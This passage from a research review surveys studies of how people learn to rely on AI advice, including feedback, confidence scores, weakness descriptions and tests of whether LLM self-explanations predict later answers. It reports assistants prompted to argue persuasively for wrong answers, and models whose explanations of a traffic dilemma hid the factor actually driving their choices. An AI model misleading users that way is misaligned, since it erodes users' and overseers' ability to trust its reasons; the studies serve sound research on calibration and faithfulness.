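where p is the initial belief and S is the number of past cases it counts for. If p is 80% and S is 10, one right answer raises the belief only to about 82%, while one wrong answer lowers it to about 73%. A person who keeps her rating at 80 after a right answer is hardly ignoring the evidence. People were in fact more likely to change their ratings when the outcome differed more from what they had expected. But these ratings concerned the AI's accuracy in general, so they can't show whether people learned which kinds of question it got wrong.

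### When nobody says which answers were right

People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and may never learn whether its answer was correct. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues studied how this affects reliance. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, then got advice on five of the questions. In most of the experiments, the advice came in a conversation with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

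In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. The fifth conversation tested whether this record affected how much people relied on the assistant.

The third of their four experiments is the most informative because it randomly assigned whether each of the 420 participants learned the correct answer after each question. About half had conversations with the assistant, while the others saw only a one-line hint that stated an answer without any argument. For the fifth question, the researchers chose the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Average confidence in those answers was 95%. The assistant then argued for the wrong answer, and the hint stated the wrong answer.

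| Type of advice | Persuaded by the wrong answer after four right ones | Persuaded by the wrong answer after four wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people followed the assistant much less if it had been wrong before. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time still persuaded 48% of people to give up a correct answer, compared with 38% for a more accurate assistant. That difference could easily be chance, so it suggests only that people hadn't learned to trust the bad assistant less, not that they trusted it more.

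The 67% figure also shows a weakness of learning from a track record. Four right answers gave these people good reason to think the assistant reliable, but no information about where it might fail. On the fifth question, it talked them out of something they knew. To catch the error, they would have needed to examine its argument, and its good record seems to have made them less likely to resist.

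On the first four questions, the conversations helped people judge individual answers. When an assistant disagreed with a participant who was getting no feedback, it persuaded the participant 81% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time if it argued for the wrong one. Hints showed no such difference (25% and 32%), so the arguments themselves probably helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who had heard four bad arguments did not rely less on the assistant in the fifth conversation.

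The explanation seems to have helped people correct individual answers without helping them learn when to trust the system. However, the comparison is exploratory, and each assistant was either always right or always wrong on these four questions, so growing trust in the helpful assistant could explain part of the gap between 81% and 48%.

Jones and colleagues also found that when people receive feedback, their trust in AI assistants falls after errors more than it grows after good advice. In their fourth experiment, which gave everyone feedback, participants sided with the assistant in 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them. That rose to 90% after four right answers and fell to 55% after two right and two wrong. With human advisers, the rate started at 50% and changed little with the adviser's record.

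### Using agreement in place of feedback

Lu and Yin found that when people get little information about an AI's performance, they compare its answers with their own and treat agreement as a sign that it is reliable, according to Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. *The Belief Update Gate* reports that, in Lu and Yin's work, such shortcuts could lead to both overreliance and underreliance.

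A simple calculation shows when the shortcut works. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the person is right with probability p_H and the AI with probability p_AI, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

p_H · p_AI + (1 − p_H) · (1 − p_AI).

Someone who is right 75% of the time will agree with a 95% accurate AI on 72.5% of questions, and with a 50% accurate AI on 50%. So she can use agreement to tell which AI is better, but the gap in agreement is only half the gap in accuracy. Someone who is right half the time will agree with either AI on half the questions, so agreement won't help her tell them apart. The better AI will look worse to someone who is right less than half the time.

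Judging an AI's reliability by how often it agrees with them also misleads people when they and the AI make the same mistakes, because agreement then raises their trust in wrong answers.

Jones and colleagues arranged the first four questions so that participants had answered half of them correctly and the assistant disagreed with them on half, whether it was helpful or not. Participants therefore couldn't judge the assistant's quality from how often it agreed with them. People who answer more than half the questions correctly might learn something about an assistant's reliability this way, even if nobody gives them the answers.

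### First impressions and expert knowledge

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) included people who could recognize errors for themselves. The 116 participants saw 40 pictures of insects and related animals, each with a name that supposedly came from an AI and a heatmap of the parts of the picture that supported the name. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants had at least a year of university training in entomology, and others knew little or nothing about it. Each participant saw either all the right names first or all the wrong names first, and rated their trust after every five pictures.

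Experts who saw the AI's wrong names first gave lower trust ratings on average than any other group. This average alone doesn't prove that the bad start biased them, because at any point before the end, the AI's record so far was worse for people who had seen its errors first. Even an unbiased person would have given it lower ratings during that time.

Changes in the ratings are better evidence. For experts who saw the right names first, the AI's running accuracy fell from 100% to 47.5%, and their trust changed more than any other group's. For experts who saw the wrong names first, accuracy rose from 0% to 47.5%, a change of similar size, but their trust changed much less. The early errors seem to have made them slow to notice that the AI was improving.

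Novices relied on the system too much because they couldn't recognize its errors. The heatmaps were unlikely to help them, because an entomologist had drawn each one to mark the parts she would use to identify the animal, and so the maps looked equally sensible whether the system's answer was right or wrong. Experts could recognize errors from their own knowledge, much as feedback revealed errors to participants in other experiments. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that people need to know something about the right answers before they can learn where a model errs.

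Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), also finds that early experiences can anchor how much people rely on an AI, leading to temporary overreliance or underreliance. One of its experiments examined early and late errors in a repeated legal task. If early cases influence reliance this strongly, an explanation could be especially useful at the start by showing whether a first error is likely to recur. Nourani and colleagues couldn't test this because all their participants saw the heatmaps.

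### What explanations add to feedback

Ahn and colleagues compared explanations with feedback. In two experiments, 1,511 people predicted how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date. They made a prediction for each couple, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their own. The AI classified about 79% of new cases correctly, more than people did on average.

Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the AI in general, or of those that mattered most for this couple. Within each of these groups, some people learned after every case whether the couple had gone on a second date and others didn't. Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by the *weight of advice*:

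(initial prediction − final prediction) / (initial prediction − AI's prediction)

A person who first estimates 40%, sees the AI predict 80% and revises to 60% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they keep their first estimate and 1 if they adopt the AI's.

Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The estimated effects of explanations were at most half as large and not reliably different from zero. Combining explanations with feedback had no detectable effect beyond what each did separately, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

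Ahn and colleagues found that people's own predictions did not become more accurate with explanations, whether or not they also received feedback. If people had become better at knowing when to rely on the AI, their predictions should have improved even if the average weight of advice stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that explanations help people learn from feedback, but participants made only ten predictions that counted, and the researchers hadn't built a pattern into the AI's errors.

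Even feedback improved accuracy only slightly, and the improvement was statistically significant in just one of the two experiments. Feedback also made some people overreact. The share of predictions that went beyond the AI's figure rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. After following the AI had made a prediction worse, people tended to follow it less on the next one, and their accuracy suffered.

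One bad outcome doesn't show that a 70% prediction was unreasonable. An explanation might help if it showed whether the AI had missed something or the outcome was bad luck, but a chart of the factors the AI used doesn't show that.

### Accuracy and the style of an explanation

In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), participants estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI had either high or low accuracy, and its explanations were either human-like or abstract. People relied more on the accurate AI, and their reliance didn't decline over the 20 cases. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the AI was accurate. Kahr and colleagues repeated the experiment and obtained comparable results.

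*It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), an earlier paper with the same design, describes the same pattern for trust.

The friendlier style increased reliance on the accurate AI and not on the other, which seems to be what a useful explanation should do. But each person used only one AI, so the result doesn't show that anyone learned which of its answers to accept. The accurate AI's advice was better on average, and the friendlier style may have just made people more willing to follow advice that already seemed good. Every participant also saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either style was better than none.

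Jones and colleagues also compared conversations, which gave people reasons, with hints, which gave only an answer. With feedback, the difference in persuasion between good and bad track records was 46 percentage points after conversations and 19 after hints. Conversations were more persuasive in general, which left more room for a difference, so the larger gap may not mean that hearing the reasons helped people learn from the record. A good record multiplied the odds of persuasion by about 7.6 after conversations and 5.2 after hints, and the researchers' main test found no reliable difference between these effects (p = .57). A secondary measure, based on changes in confidence, just reached significance (p = .049).

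These assistants were trying to persuade participants, and a model that gave its actual reasons might have taught participants more. Reasons also had little to add in this task, because each assistant had been entirely right or entirely wrong on the first four questions, and participants who saw the correct answers could learn its record by counting.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) propose that an assistant give arguments for its answer when the user's trust is low and against it when trust is high. They report benefits for laypeople answering science questions and for doctors making diagnoses. This approach aims to offset misplaced trust during each decision, which would not necessarily help people judge the assistant's reliability more accurately once the explanations stop.

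None of these studies shows that explanations improve later reliance more than feedback alone does. Ahn and colleagues came closest to testing this and found no benefit, but their participants saw the explanations throughout. Explanations would be most likely to help when an AI's errors follow a pattern that people could understand but would take a long time to find from feedback alone.

Bansal and colleagues' game could provide a fair test if every player received feedback, half also saw which features Marvin had used for each label, and all players later judged new objects without that help. With six features, an explanation that narrowed the relevant ones to three would reduce the possible two-feature rules after one error from 15 to three. The explanation would help only if it showed the features behind Marvin's errors, because a feature can affect an AI's answers without being related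 to its mistakes.

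## Experiments that tell people directly where a system fails

If a developer knew that the AI in the assembly-line game failed on small circles, they could tell the players, who would then not have to work out the rule from explanations or by losing money. Telling people where a system is weak is therefore an alternative to explaining single answers when the aim is to improve how people rely on later ones.

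The table compares what different kinds of information would tell the contract reviewer, using invented figures.

| Information | Example | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | "Right on 90% of contracts" | Which contracts make up the other 10% |
| Accuracy on similar cases | "Right on 11 of 20 past contracts like this one" | What makes these contracts difficult |
| Confidence score | "60% sure of this answer" | Whether such answers really are right 60% of the time |
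| Description of a weakness | "Often wrong when the file contains amendments" | Whether this file contains any |
| Explanation of the answer | The quoted clause and the counted days | Whether the answer is right, and whether any fault will recur |

### Overall accuracy and similar past cases

In a controlled study, *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Wang, Gurney and colleagues (2026) gave 272 participants information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, which they call the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Telling people how the AI had performed on past cases similar to the current one improved their decisions, and was especially useful when the AI was wrong but confident.

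An overall accuracy figure may even do harm. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which showing people any accuracy figure made them rely on the AI more, even a figure of 50% on a task with two options.

Some users see the limits of an overall performance figure. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from explanations, one participant called overall performance "too general" and wanted to know why a self-driving car was slowing down in a particular case. Another valued a breakdown of performance by road and weather conditions because it showed how far to trust the car on rainy days.

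Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment made better decisions but didn't report understanding the system any better. The researchers suggest that calibration develops through exposure rather than explanation. But the result could also have occurred if participants only read the figure for each case and learned nothing lasting. Reported understanding is weak evidence either way, since Palod and colleagues found that people can think they understand a system when they don't.

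### Confidence scores

A confidence score applies to one answer. Scores are *well calibrated* if they match the system's record, so that nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence are right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy argued early on, in 2020, for adjusting trust case by case with the help of confidence scores. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in the 2020 study were more likely to trust the AI when its confidence was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%.

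Fregosi and colleagues tested how misleading confidence labels affect the benefit of AI advice. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice was labeled high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, right answers were labeled high confidence and wrong ones low. On seven, these labels were reversed, and the other five were labeled medium. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with suitable labels, but by only 2 points on the seven with misleading ones.

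Everyone used the same AI, whose high and low confidence labels were misleading almost as often as they were helpful, so these figures don't compare a well-calibrated system with a badly calibrated one. Someone who accepted high-confidence advice and ignored low-confidence advice would gain from the helpful labels and lose from the misleading ones, which is roughly what happened. The experiment therefore shows that people follow confidence labels whether or not the labels are accurate. The 20-point gain is also larger than we could expect from a real confidence score, because even well-calibrated answers at 90% confidence are wrong one time in ten. The two sets also contained different puzzles, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

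Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared separate systems in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. In their first experiment, 126 people chose which of three cities a photograph showed, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence differed between groups.

| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | Noticed the mismatch |
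|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

A mismatch of ten points reduced the benefit people got from the advice by around 40%, and most people didn't notice the mismatch. They received no feedback in this experiment. Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to reinterpret a misleading score when they get immediate feedback.

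An accurate score may not be enough, either. Cao and colleagues had people screen photographs of skin for cancer with an AI's help. Replacing the AI's raw confidence with a calibrated percentage had no significant benefit. Presenting the calibrated figure as a frequency helped people adjust their reliance better and made them less attached to their first answer. A frequency presents the probability as a record of similar cases, so this result fits the one from Wang and colleagues.

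People also don't fully use the scores they see, as happened with the students in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment. Even someone who uses a score well may never learn which kinds of case the AI gets wrong, and would then be no better prepared if the score disappeared.

### Describing a system's weak spots

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested behaviour descriptions, which state how an AI performs on a particular kind of case, for example that it tends to confuse two species of bird. They contrast these with explanations, which try to show why a system produced an output.

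The 225 participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone and others had a simulated AI. Each person saw 30 cases. The AI was 95% accurate on 20 ordinary cases, and the other ten came from two weak spots, where it was 40% and 20% accurate. In the bird task, the weak spots were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker. One group with the AI also saw a description beside each of these ten cases, such as a note that the model was 20% accurate for that type.

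People with the AI and the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate. People who had the AI without descriptions fell in between, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from either group's. The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer identified them less accurately than people working alone, but people who also saw the descriptions did not.

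The descriptions also seemed to make people rely more on the AI for ordinary cases, where it was nearly always right. Cabrera and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that the AI looks more dependable when its failures fall into a few clearly marked groups.

In the review task, the descriptions did not help people on the reviews where the AI was weak. The researchers think people didn't know what to do once they doubted the AI. People apparently didn't realize that, since every review was either genuine or fake, reversing the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time in the weaker group. Adding instructions to the descriptions might have worked better.

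People who saw descriptions became more accurate as they went along, by an estimated 18 percentage points over the 30 reviews and 9 over the 30 birds. But the descriptions stayed on the screen throughout and marked which cases belonged to a weak spot. Without this help, people would have to remember the system's weak spots and recognize the cases that belong to them.

### Teaching people before they use a system

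Training can try to build that skill in advance. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, taught people with a few carefully chosen examples. People either answered each question about a Wikipedia passage themselves or handed it to a simulated AI, which was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others.

To choose the examples, the researchers modelled a learner who applies each lesson to similar cases and otherwise follows her old habits. An algorithm added one example at a time, each time choosing the one that would most reduce this learner's errors. Assuming that the learner never applies a lesson to cases where it doesn't hold, they proved that this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement from the best set of the same size.

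Participants in the first group worked through nine examples. In each, they answered a question or handed it to the AI, then saw the right answer and the AI's answer. They then saw two related questions that marked the limits of the lesson, along with words typical of the topic, and wrote down a rule in their own words. A second group studied examples chosen and highlighted with LIME and also wrote down lessons, but didn't see the related questions or topic words. A third group had no training.

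Everyone then got 15 new questions without feedback. The two trained groups saw neither the AI's answers nor any explanations, so this is close to a clean test of calibration. The scores below measure how closely answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | All questions | Answered alone | Handed to the AI | Drew the right lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen examples with topic information | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 25 of 50 |
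| Examples with LIME highlights | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 14 of 50 |
| None, but saw the AI's answers | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 | – |

Training with topic information helped people recognize questions they could answer well themselves, but not questions they should hand over to the AI. The AI scored 50.7 on the questions they handed over and 46.7 overall, so their selection was little better than random. The trained group's overall score matched that of the untrained group, which had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers before deciding.

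The main obstacle was drawing the right lesson. Of the 25 people who failed to do so, 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. People who drew the right lessons scored 62.8 and the rest scored 53.5, though the successful learners may also have been more careful in general. Even the successful learners often failed to follow their own rules.

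In a later study, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, wrote the rules for people. Their method searches for a group of similar cases N in which people's existing habits cost them accuracy. It scores each group by

G(N) = Σ (loss under old habits − loss under the new rule),

summed over the cases in N. A true rule that people already follow therefore scores zero. A language model then describes each group in words and refines the description by comparing cases inside the group with similar ones outside it.

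Training with these rules improved people's accuracy by 5.2% when they looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, but had no effect when they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many school and professional subjects. Showing people the rules' recommendations during that task, without any training, made them do worse.

### Why teaching failed on one task

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated the disappointing MMLU result. They first asked whether the AI's errors had any pattern worth teaching, using two measures for a group of cases:

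- *Coverage* is the share of all the AI's errors that fall in the group.
- *Error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones.

In the earlier worked example, type B is well worth teaching because it has a coverage of 81% and an error ratio of 1. Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least one answer in three was wrong. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo, the model in the MMLU experiment, had five such groups. Together, these groups covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, covering 11.2%, so someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine in ten errors. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison suggests that teaching weak spots may become less useful as models improve and their remaining errors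 become more scattered.

Poor descriptions were a more likely cause of the failure. The researchers checked how well different methods recovered known patterns, rating each match from 1 to 5. Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged above 3.25. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often came close to 4.

Measuring accuracy may also have hidden some learning, because a person can know that the AI will probably get a question wrong and still be unable to answer it herself. Stringham and colleagues therefore repeated the training with the original descriptions and asked 20 people, before and after the training, whether they would use the AI for each question. Eighteen became better at anticipating its failures (p = .0009).

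This supports teaching, but the study had no untrained comparison group, used the same questions both times, and recruited doctoral students and their friends. On questions that matched none of the taught patterns, accuracy rose from 0% to 63%, which the patterns can't explain. People may have changed how willing they were to use the AI in general. They also misapplied some descriptions. On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64% to 12%.

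### How naming a weakness can lower trust in everything

In a second experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues told 126 new participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right. They also gave feedback after each practice photograph and reported the AI's overall performance. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the problem, and people followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

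Some loss of trust in the overconfident AI was reasonable, since it was right less often than its scores implied. The underconfident AI was right more often than its scores implied, so learning this should have raised trust in its answers. Instead, average trust in its predictions was 4.4, compared with 5.0 in the first experiment. People seem to have taken a fault in the confidence scores as a sign that the whole system was poor.

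An experiment at Delft University of Technology, reported in *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), suggests another way this can happen. With an AI's advice and highlights, 234 people judged ten hotel reviews, then eight more, then another ten. For three of the four groups, the middle eight were a debugging exercise in which participants corrected misleading highlights, decided whether the AI was right, and received feedback on both. The researchers hoped the exercise would make people more critical and help them rely on the AI more appropriately.

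After the exercise, people relied less on the AI when it was right, but not when it was wrong. People who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one 30% of the time, down from 38%. People who had started with a right answer switched to the AI's wrong one 39% of the time, up from 36%. Accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. Reliance on right advice fell most, from 43% to 29%, in the group that saw the AI's worst cases first.

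The exercise may not have caused all of this, because the changes did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the one that did no debugging. If it did contribute, the choice of examples is a likely reason. The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each main set but on only four of the eight in the exercise. Examples chosen to show weaknesses make a system look worse than it is, and people were already underrating this one, putting its score at about six out of ten both before and after.

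Reliance also depends on how people judge their own performance. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logical reasoning questions with an AI's advice. People who overrated themselves relied on the AI too little. A tutorial that showed participants the right answers and explained their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. Those who had overrated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but the improvements were limited and not statistically significant. Participants who had underrated themselves relied on it less appropriately after the tutorial and performed significantly worse.

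The researchers suggest that the tutorial led these people to believe, wrongly, that they were better than the AI. Before the tutorial, their mistaken beliefs about their own accuracy and the AI's may have cancelled out. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time and the AI 75%, but she believes the figures are 45% and 55%. She rightly follows the AI. If a tutorial corrects only her estimate of her own accuracy, she now thinks she is more accurate than the AI and stops following it.

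In Cabrera and colleagues' study, telling people where the AI was weak seemed to increase their reliance on it elsewhere. The descriptions specified exactly which cases were affected, and participants had been told that the AI was 90% accurate overall. When a warning doesn't make clear which cases it covers, people can act on it only by trusting the AI less on every case. In the worked example, someone who knew that the AI was weak on type B but couldn't recognize type B might do every case herself, which would lower her accuracy from 81.5% to 75%.

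### What an explanation could still teach

Every statement about a system's past performance depends on past cases with known right answers. If the system was right on 11 of 20 similar contracts, its true accuracy on them could plausibly be from about a third to three quarters. There is no record for a new kind of contract.

An explanation can help with kinds of cases that no performance table covers yet, because it may show the cause of an error. Suppose a contract's notice period runs from delivery of the goods instead of signing, and the reviewer has never seen the system handle a contract like it. According to its explanation, the system counted from the date of signing. She can correct the answer and, if the explanation reflects what the system did, expect the same mistake whenever a period starts with some later event, such as an inspection or a first payment.

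A participant in Cabrera and colleagues' bird task drew a similarly general lesson without any explanation or description, noticing that the AI usually got the main class of bird right but could get the subclass wrong. That rule covers the wrens and the woodpeckers, and it is also a reason to be careful with other closely related species.

None of these experiments tested whether explanations help people find causes like this. In Mozannar and colleagues' first study, people who studied LIME highlights drew the right lessons less often than those who saw topic information. But the lessons were about topics, so a direct description of the topic was bound to have an advantage over highlighted words from single questions.

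Stringham and colleagues came closer when they gave GPT-4o the chains of thought behind a model's wrong answers and asked it to describe what the errors had in common. Including the chains of thought raised the descriptions' average match with the known pattern from 3.0 to 3.7 for GPT-4o's own errors, but lowered it from 3.9 to 3.0 for those of another model, Claude 3 Opus. The descriptions that got worse tended to mention how complex a problem was or how many steps it took, instead of the mathematical concept involved. But the known patterns were labels for school topics, so a description that correctly identified long calculations as the cause of the errors would have received a low score.

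## Tests of whether an explanation helps predict a model's other answers

An explanation that shows why a system gave one answer should help people predict its answers to similar questions. Tests of simulatability measure whether it does. An observer sees a question and a model's answer, with or without the model's explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to a related question. If observers predict better with the explanation, they have learned something about the model's behavior beyond that one case. Calibration depends on such learning, but it also requires things the task doesn't measure.

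### How the test developed

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed judging explanations by how well they help people predict a model's outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared people's predictions before and after they saw explanations, and distinguished two versions of the task. In *forward simulation*, people predict the model's output for the same input that the explanation concerns, so the explanation may give the answer away. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see one input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. Later studies of language models mostly use counterfactual simulation, usually with a follow-up question as the changed input.

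*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to explanations in ordinary prose. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it does, the false explanation has led to a correct prediction. A reader who knows that penguins can't fly has also found a question the model gets wrong.

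A sensible explanation can lead people to predict a model's other answers incorrectly. GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it would be hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no".

Chen, Zhong and colleagues measure two qualities of an explanation. Let C be the set of follow-up questions for which a reader can infer the model's answer from the explanation.

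- *Precision* is the share of questions in C on which the reader's inference matches the model's actual answer.
- *Generality* is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in C. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it settles a wider variety of questions.

On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%. This counts only the follow-up questions that the explanations settled, which were just under 60% of the total. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (a correlation of about 0.01), so readers can't use plausibility to judge whether an explanation is safe to generalize from.

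Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, since a reader could guess many answers without it. To check that readers were using the explanations, Chen, Zhong and colleagues made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions made with and without the explanation. The study used explanations by 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions. The models included some that were current in January 2026, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and smaller open ones. Five language models, four of them among the 18, made the predictions. Each question had two possible answers. A typical question described a patient and asked whether he had heart disease. Others concerned diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff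 turnover, bank marketing and traffic dilemmas.

The choice of follow-up questions largely determines what such a test measures. If the follow-up is too different from the original, the predictor needs facts that the explanation doesn't contain. For example, a model might compare weights to conclude that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. Someone who knows this still can't predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill without knowing what it believes a dollar bill weighs. Follow-ups made by editing the original can also describe unrealistic cases, such as an executive on a very low salary.

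Mayne and colleagues therefore took the follow-ups for six of the seven topics from existing datasets. Five of these datasets contain real records, and the sixth, on staff turnover, contains synthetic ones. They sorted figures such as age into bands and paired each record with others that differed from it in at most two features. They also made sure the follow-ups included both true outcomes, such as patients with and without heart disease. They generated the traffic dilemmas, the seventh topic, separately.

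Their measure is the *normalized simulatability gain*:

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the average shares of follow-up answers that the five predictors get right with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third, so explanations removed a third of the prediction errors. A rise from 90% to 93.3% gives the same gain. A negative gain means explanations made predictions worse.

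Explanations helped for all 18 models. The gain ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, where the predictors' accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. The gain was 34.7% for GPT-5.2 and 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Across topics, it ranged from 6.0% for traffic dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

Some of the improvement came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors wrongly expected a different one between 17% and 39% of the time without explanations, and between 12% and 20% of the time with them. Someone who always predicted no change would never make this mistake, but would miss every real change. So part of the gain may come from predictors becoming more cautious about predicting change, without learning much about what drives the model's answers.

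Explanations also helped weaker predictors more. They removed about a third of the errors made by the three weaker predictors, but just under a quarter of those made by the two stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In a further test with one model, the gain shrank as follow-ups differed from the original in more features. This matters for calibration because a competence model has to cover whole kinds of case, including ones that don't closely resemble the case explained.

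For the Qwen 3 models, whose full chains of thought were available, the explanations written for users consistently improved predictions more than the chains of thought did. The chains were more than five times as long, so predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant parts.

### How much depends on the model's own account

A predictor might benefit from any sensible reason for an answer, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

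The models' own explanations worked slightly better than the substitutes in every family. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. For Gemma 3, it was 35.0% and 33.2%. Across the five families, the substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the gain from the models' own explanations.

Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they reach their answers. In one of their cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave her job soon. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, while Sonnet emphasized her low salary and junior position given her age and education. In the follow-up, she had more education and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she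 would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's follow-up answer when they read that model's explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other model's.

Such cases are the exception, though. Substitutes work nearly as well on average, so most of the measured gain can't be evidence that a model has described its own reasoning accurately. Much of the gain probably comes from reasons that many models share, such as the expectation that newer employees are more likely to leave.

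### Explanations that misled every predictor

After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong on the follow-up question in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but their definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so some of the answers may simply have been hard to predict.

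In one traffic dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation was that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into other people. When the follow-up swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

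Someone who read either explanation would expect the car to stay on course both times. The model's choices instead fit a preference for sparing women, which neither explanation mentioned. Each model answered each question only once, so a particular switch could have been random. But Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and found that inconsistent answers accounted for only a minority of the failed predictions.

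The missing information was usually not about sensitive characteristics. In the income questions, for example, highly misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed than when they didn't. They were more common when education or occupation changed, perhaps because models are worse at describing how they weigh such factors.

### A test with people

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used both model judges and people as observers. They took answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 to yes-or-no questions like those Chen, Zhong and colleagues had used, and created follow-up questions in seven ways. Some follow-ups changed a single word, such as asking whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car instead of a car. Others added facts or reversed an assumption.

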